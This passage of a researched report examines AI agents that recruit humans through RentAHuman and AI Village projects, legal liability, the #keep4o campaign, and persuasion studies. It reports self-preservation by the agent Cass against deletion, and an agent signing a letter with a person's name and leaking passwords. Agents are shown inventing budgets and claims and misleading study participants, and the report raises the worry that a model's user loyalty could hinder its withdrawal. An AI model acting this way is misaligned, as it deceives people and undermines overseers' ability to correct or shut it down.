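Meeting these requirements can take as long as the job itself. If an errand pays $10 and takes 15 minutes, the worker earns $40 an hour. If filming it, uploading the video and proving their identity take another 15 minutes, the worker earns $20 an hour, and a stranger now has their face and name. The listings do not show how often workers actually supplied all this, and the coders could not always separate proof of a task from the task itself, since someone hired to take a photo has to send it anyway.

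YeckehZaare also tried to find the requirements automatically with hand-written keyword rules, which caught only about a tenth of the listings that asked for proof of identity. These rules had a different purpose from Mehta and Deshkumar's, but their failure is a reason to doubt that simple wording checks would work as well on new postings as they did on old ones.

Proof protects the requester from a worker who takes the money and skips the job, as in the warehouse case in the introduction. On RentAHuman the requester can also cheat the worker. One of the February researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The requester never accepted the application, so no payment was due. Of the 37 postings marked as completed that month, 35 had no worker recorded as hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters were widely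 taking work without paying. Their experience shows that this can happen, but some requesters may have changed their minds and closed the listing.

### Why the two shares are not comparable

In the May data, 71 of the 778 RentAHuman tasks (9%) had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester. The two studies measured different things, so the difference between February's figure of a third and May's 9% doesn't show that the share of work coming from AI fell.

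| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Postings that arrived through the API or MCP | Tasks whose requester had an agent or bot label |
| Result | 99 of 303 (32.7%) | 71 of 778 (9.1%) |
| AI activity it would miss | An AI agent using the ordinary website | An AI agent labelled as human |
| Human activity it could include | A person posting through the API | A person who chose the label "bot" |

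The February data also had a label, but it was nearly useless because it read "human" for 300 of the 303 postings, including all 99 that came through the API or MCP. Counting labels in both months would give a rise from zero to 9%, but that could just mean requesters or the site had begun to fill in the label differently. Neither study can show whether AI agents were doing more of the hiring in May than in February.

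The May labels also cover very few requesters. The 71 tasks appeared under 19 names, and one name accounted for about half of the tasks. Of the tasks with an agent or bot label, 75% required physical action, compared with 45% of those labelled human, as one would expect if software hires people to do what it cannot. Tasks with an agent or bot label also appeared to require repeated work or evidence more than twice as often, but the difference reversed when that one name was excluded. YeckehZaare treats the comparison as a hypothesis for a later study.

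### A crime made of errands

In Porto, someone earned €9 by walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing, which iProfesional describes, gave no reason for the task. It was probably a joke, but the worker could not be sure.

The JURIST commentary describes how someone could misuse this willingness. An AI agent could ask several people for one ordinary fact each about the same person. No single fact would look sinister, but the agent and whoever instructed it would be the only ones with all the answers, which together would form a record of where that person lives and goes.

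Workers who became suspicious could refuse, but one person who accepts is enough, as with the couriers who declined low-paying orders. The typical posting in February had 29 applicants. If each had a 90% chance of turning down a task that looked wrong, and they decided independently, the chance that all 29 would refuse is only about 5%. The platform could notice a pattern more easily than workers could, since Mehta and Deshkumar spotted the seven library calls from public data alone.

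### Who could be liable

English law has long treated someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime as the one who committed it. The unwitting person is called an "innocent agent". Krook's example is a man named Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder and did not convict his wife.

The same reasoning applies when a person deliberately uses an AI agent to hire people for a crime. The user is liable because they intended the crime, and their conversation with the AI may be evidence. A worker who knew the purpose is also liable, and one who suspected it but avoided asking might be, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge.

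The reasoning fails if nobody intended the crime. Krook imagines a user who asks an AI agent to make a lot of money and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people to run the meetings. The user did not want this, the developer did not foresee it, and the workers may have thought the business was lawful. The AI is not a legal person, so no court can convict it.

Krook shows how wide this gap is by assessing the liability of four parties (the user, the AI, the developer and the worker) in five situations. Of the 20 combinations, one leads to clear liability, ten depend on what someone knew, intended or neglected, and nine lead to none. The count exaggerates the problem, because five of the nine concern the AI itself, which cannot be liable in any situation, and a victim needs only one responsible person. The serious gaps are the cases in which the workers knew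 nothing and either the AI went beyond its instructions or nobody can identify the user.

Krook's main remedy is *strict liability*, which makes people answerable for harm even if they neither intended it nor were careless. British law already applies it to anyone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species. Krook would apply it to users and workers where a risk is common knowledge, and to developers for society-wide harm. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, and would let courts judge a developer's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian law does with companies. He rejects punishing the AI itself because its user could open a new account and start again.

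Strict liability suits users much better than workers. A user can limit an agent's budget, read its messages and decide not to give it a credit card. A worker sees one task, often for about $25, and cannot find out whether the requester is human. Krook himself warns that when the user is anonymous, the police may be tempted to pursue the worker as the only person they can find. He also suggests a narrower duty, which would require workers to make inquiries when a request is obviously suspicious, such as one to accept a huge transfer of money.

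Instead of new offences, the JURIST commentary proposes the principle that the law should judge such arrangements by who actually has control, whatever the paperwork says. It draws on the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who argued in 1986 that a company could replace all its people with machines without changing its legal status. The principle would help with unpaid wages as well as crime, because an AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, and a worker needs to know whether to sue the developer, the account holder or the platform. But it does not settle the hardest case, in which an agent with a vague goal writes an unlawful instruction that nobody reviews. The user had the power to stop the agent but was not controlling it at the time.

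### Whose idea was the task?

The founder, Liteplo, told reporters in the autumn that the postings usually come from people who run or use AI agents, according to iProfesional. The outlet adds that the labels depend on what each user declares. A person may write a task and have software post it, or may set a broad goal and leave the agent to decide that hiring someone would help.

There is some evidence of agents making that decision. Semafor, relaying a report in *Wired*, describes an agent helping to run a convention that noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. If that is accurate, the AI chose the errand itself to serve a goal a person had set. In February an account called "Cursor Agent" posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that its user might not have known about the posts, but they could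 not rule out that a person was directing it.

Other examples are weaker evidence than they seem. An account called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." The researchers think an AI probably wrote the posting by itself, but anyone can ask a language model to write in that voice, and the site's publicity gave people a reason to post such jokes.

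No documented case on RentAHuman shows an AI agent hiring someone for a purpose that its user had not given it or would have opposed. This fits a broader pattern. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, found clearer growth in the ways AI systems can act on the world than in the evidence that they can act on their own in ways outsiders can check.

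The absence of such a case is weak evidence about whether one could happen. An agent with a funded account can send the same request whether or not its user asked for it, and the worker will see the same listing. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that the site show how each posting arrived and require a person to approve risky ones. Showing how postings arrived would identify more of those made by software, but not whose idea each task was. To determine that, an investigator would need the instructions the agent received and a record of the steps it took afterwards, and neither study had access to these.

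## People who act for an AI without pay

A worker on RentAHuman can run an errand for the money, without caring who wants it done or why, but people who help an AI for free need another reason. In June 2025, volunteers in San Francisco helped a group of AI agents stage an event at the agents' request, mostly out of curiosity. Two months later, ChatGPT users began a campaign to save a model they had grown fond of, although no AI had asked them to. Thousands of people eventually joined.

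### A reading in Dolores Park

In the AI Village project, AI Digest gives AI agents from several companies their own computers, internet access and a shared chat, and publishes what they do. In spring 2025, four agents ran for two hours a day, and anyone could talk to them in the chat. Their goal, which they had partly chosen themselves, was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

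AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes how the agents wrote "Resonance", an interactive science fiction story, then made slides and a sign-up form and advertised the event on Twitter. They had much more trouble finding a venue. In 26 days they sent eight emails to venues. One venue quoted $7,500, but the agents had no money, although OpenAI's o3 had invented a budget.

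People solved most of the practical problems. The table also draws on AI Digest's AI-written summary of the project's logs, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, and on the account of Larissa Schiavo, who hosted the event.

| Problem | What people did |
|---|---|
| The agents could not phone a library about a room | A chat user offered to call, then pointed out that they could book online |
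| After about three weeks they still had no venue | Staff told them to stop looking and pick a public park |
| They spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had made up | Users and staff told them repeatedly that it had never existed |
| Their links to the sign-up form did not work | Users taught them to paste links instead of retyping them |
| They needed someone to read the story aloud | Schiavo volunteered the day before, after seeing a tweet |
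| The park had poor phone coverage | Schiavo brought a satellite internet connection |
| Part of the story made no sense during the reading | Schiavo told the agents, who edited the slides |

In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo explains why she helped the agents. She works with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, but she was not sure the agents could benefit from her help. She was curious, free that evening and happy to speak in public. She also thought an example of people responding kindly to a harmless request from an AI would be useful.

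Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered her offer within 15 minutes with the time, the place and a list of duties. When she did not reply at once, the agents described her in their notes as their "PRIMARY HOPE". She writes that the phrase both filled her with dread and flattered her. The agents then went offline until the next evening. She emailed them three times, decided to go anyway, and received the story 52 minutes before she was due to read it.

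AI Village counted 23 people at the event. Schiavo knew most of them, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, and others were interested in AI safety. One reported flying in from Texas. The event shows that AI agents could find willing helpers among people who already followed AI closely, but it is much weaker evidence about what ordinary strangers would do.

Schiavo's case also shows how much a principal gains from a helper who knows the purpose of the work. The clerk at Andon Market could not sell two mugs while the AI manager was offline. Schiavo also went most of a day without instructions, but she knew the agents' goal and was free to fill in what they had left out.

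### Stronger agents and smaller crowds

AI Digest closed the chat to outsiders soon afterwards. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the agents then sold about $200 of merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment and gained 98 subscribers for a blog in a week, with much less help. Many of their customers and readers were viewers of the project.

The agents also tried to send about 300 emails promoting an anti-poverty tool and a game. Most went to addresses that did not exist, and most contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Staff had to stop the agents from misleading the experiment's participants about payment and ethical approval. Staff later told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, so the 2026 results probably understate how many people an unrestricted agent could reach.

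In February 2026, AI agents tried to organise clean-ups of two parks, in New York and San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, nobody answered their formal requests for human helpers. Thirteen people signed up after seeing the project online, and one of them promoted it on Tumblr and brought her own group. The agents' documents gave an address three miles from the New York park until an agent noticed the mistake. The summary ends before the planned clean-up, so it does not show how many of the thirteen turned up. One volunteer cleaned a park in Philadelphia on their own initiative and sent photographs.

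The agents also repeated a charity drive that had raised about $2,000 in 2025, but the newer models raised only $510. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to the novelty having worn off and to fewer people following along, partly because they could no longer join the chat. The agents also aimed most of their appeals at other AI agents.

On 13 June 2026 the agents held a second event in San Francisco. This time AI Digest assigned Schiavo to help from the start. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, she signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and collected the printing. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came. Some agents missed their cues, and when a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three of them confidently identified it as three different things.

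These were one-off events with different goals and rules, so they cannot show that better models attract fewer volunteers. They do suggest that people did not volunteer mainly because the agents were competent. If people volunteer because it is unusual for an AI to ask for help, fewer will respond as such requests become common.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Users were posting petitions and protests within hours, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers a few days later.

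Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts, written in that first week or so. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A user with a creative business complained of losing a working partner without notice. Lai concludes that taking away users' choice was a key reason private complaints became a collective protest. The posts can show that language about lost choice appeared alongside language about rights, but not that one caused the other.

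The dispute continued after the model's return. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called this a "calculated breach of trust". *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that other users were trying to make their own replacements.

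Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way GPT-4o responded, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count under two reasons. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort the posts and could not assign a main theme to 23% of the usable ones, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

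OpenAI made real concessions. It kept GPT-4o available for another six months, gave about two weeks' notice the second time, and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to later models. OpenAI (2026) said users' feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it went ahead with the retirement, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because it also counts free users, who could not. For every 100 million users, 0.1% is still 100,000 people, far more than ever posted under the hashtag.

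The February protest was louder than the one in August but achieved less. One plausible reason is that OpenAI had moved most customers to newer models in the months between, so it had less to lose.

### Defenders it had not recruited

There is no sign that GPT-4o directed this campaign. Wu's classification does not list a request for help from the model among the main reasons. Some users may have had GPT-4o draft their posts, but it would then have been helping with a campaign they had chosen. Like the Tlaxcalans who marched with Cortés, the users had their own aim, which was to keep something they valued.

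The model still benefited from the protest, and this may matter for safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a paper on how successive GPT models handle emotional conversations, relays one researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally responsive can lead users to oppose its removal. The paper treats the protest as grief, while Wu gives more weight to users' judgements about fairness and quality. Users with either motive could put pressure on a company that needed to withdraw a model because it had turned out to be dangerous. The model would not have to plan this, since a company that trains models to please people may produce such loyalty by accident. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

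Some users seem to have acted on an AI's prompting. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes AI "personas" that developed in conversations and convinced users to do things that served the personas' apparent interests, such as helping more personas to "awaken". In a reply to readers, the author suggests that users act partly from altruism and partly from a sense of importance that the AI has encouraged. This is closer to an AI directing people than anything in the GPT-4o campaign. But the essay generalises from cases its author came across, and it is hard to tell how much of the idea for these actions came from the users.

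### Cass and the mugs

The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis tested what an AI agent would do when it badly needed help. For about two weeks, they gave an agent called Cass access to email, social media accounts and a payment card. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that Cass set up an online shop selling mugs with a programmer's joke on them. Its makers then told it they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m.

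Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor and explained the deadline, approached the Science Museum in London and posted repeatedly on social media, but nobody bought a mug. GPT-4o's defenders had used it for months, whereas the people Cass wrote to had never heard of Cass and may have taken the message for a sales trick. However, Cass tried for only one night, and some of them may not have read the message in time.

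An earlier task came closer to using people without their knowledge. Fry asked Cass to report a pothole. Cass filed a complaint, then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with her name. Anyone in the MP's office who acted on that letter would have thought they were helping a constituent.

The threat of deletion worked much better on Cass than on the people it wrote to. Fry, pretending to be an engineer called George, told Cass that its memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Her team had warned Cass not to tell George anything sensitive, but Cass gave him its passwords and posted them on a public website.

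### Changing a mind and getting a signature

The people in these cases chose to pay attention to an AI. Researchers can better estimate how much an AI changes what people think or do by running experiments that compare people who talked to it with similar people who did not.

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured only opinions. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, shifted ratings almost 12 points further than in a control group. The researchers had told it to persuade people, which ChatGPT's users had not done. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

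In a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on people's opinions remained. That is a lasting change for one short conversation, but people can agree more strongly with a statement without giving anything up, and the study did not test whether anyone acted on their new opinion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments involving 6,923 participants. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, though the debaters had prepared for hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and short messages, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. An AI might therefore lose some of its advantage in a spoken conversation, because it could not deliver 300 words at once.

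In the last of these experiments, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. The canvassers had to type, which may not suit people who usually win donors over in person.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also measured behaviour, in two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. If 30 people in 100 would have signed anyway, about 50 would sign after talking to the AI. The researchers found no evidence that the AI's effects on opinions and on behaviour were correlated. An AI that is good at changing people's minds may therefore not be good at getting them to act, and we cannot infer from the 12-point shift in opinion how many people would act on it.

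These results describe only people who had agreed to take part in a study and were already in the conversation. Suppose an AI writes to 10,000 strangers and 1% of them reply. If talking to it makes each of those 100 people 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, it gains about 20 signatures. It would probably gain fewer volunteers for a Saturday clean-up, which takes much longer than signing a petition. The AI Village's agents had most of their trouble getting people to reply.

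### Advice to cheat and orders from a robot

Other researchers have asked whether people follow an AI's instructions as readily as a person's. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues had participants roll a die in private and report the result, with higher numbers earning more money. Participants lied more after reading advice that encouraged dishonesty, whether a language model or a person had written it. Advice to be honest had no effect from either source. These results were the same whether or not participants were told who had written the advice.

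This study measured what people did, and the AI's advice was as effective as a human's at getting them to lie. But they earned money by lying, so the advice may have given them an excuse for something they already wanted to do. That is much easier than persuading someone to give up an evening without pay.

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Derek Cormier and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot's orders to keep doing unpleasant work. They asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand, a job so dull that most wanted to stop. When a person gave the orders, 86% continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% when a small humanoid robot gave them. Those who continued for the robot often argued with it first.

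Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Dolinski found no such gap in 2023, when they put a robot in the experimenter's place in a shortened version of Milgram's study. Nine in ten participants pressed all ten switches, the same proportion as with a human experimenter. The two experiments were small and used different tasks, so they do not settle how much less authority a machine has than a person. In both, the robot gave its orders in a laboratory to people researchers had invited, so some participants may have been obeying the university more than the robot.
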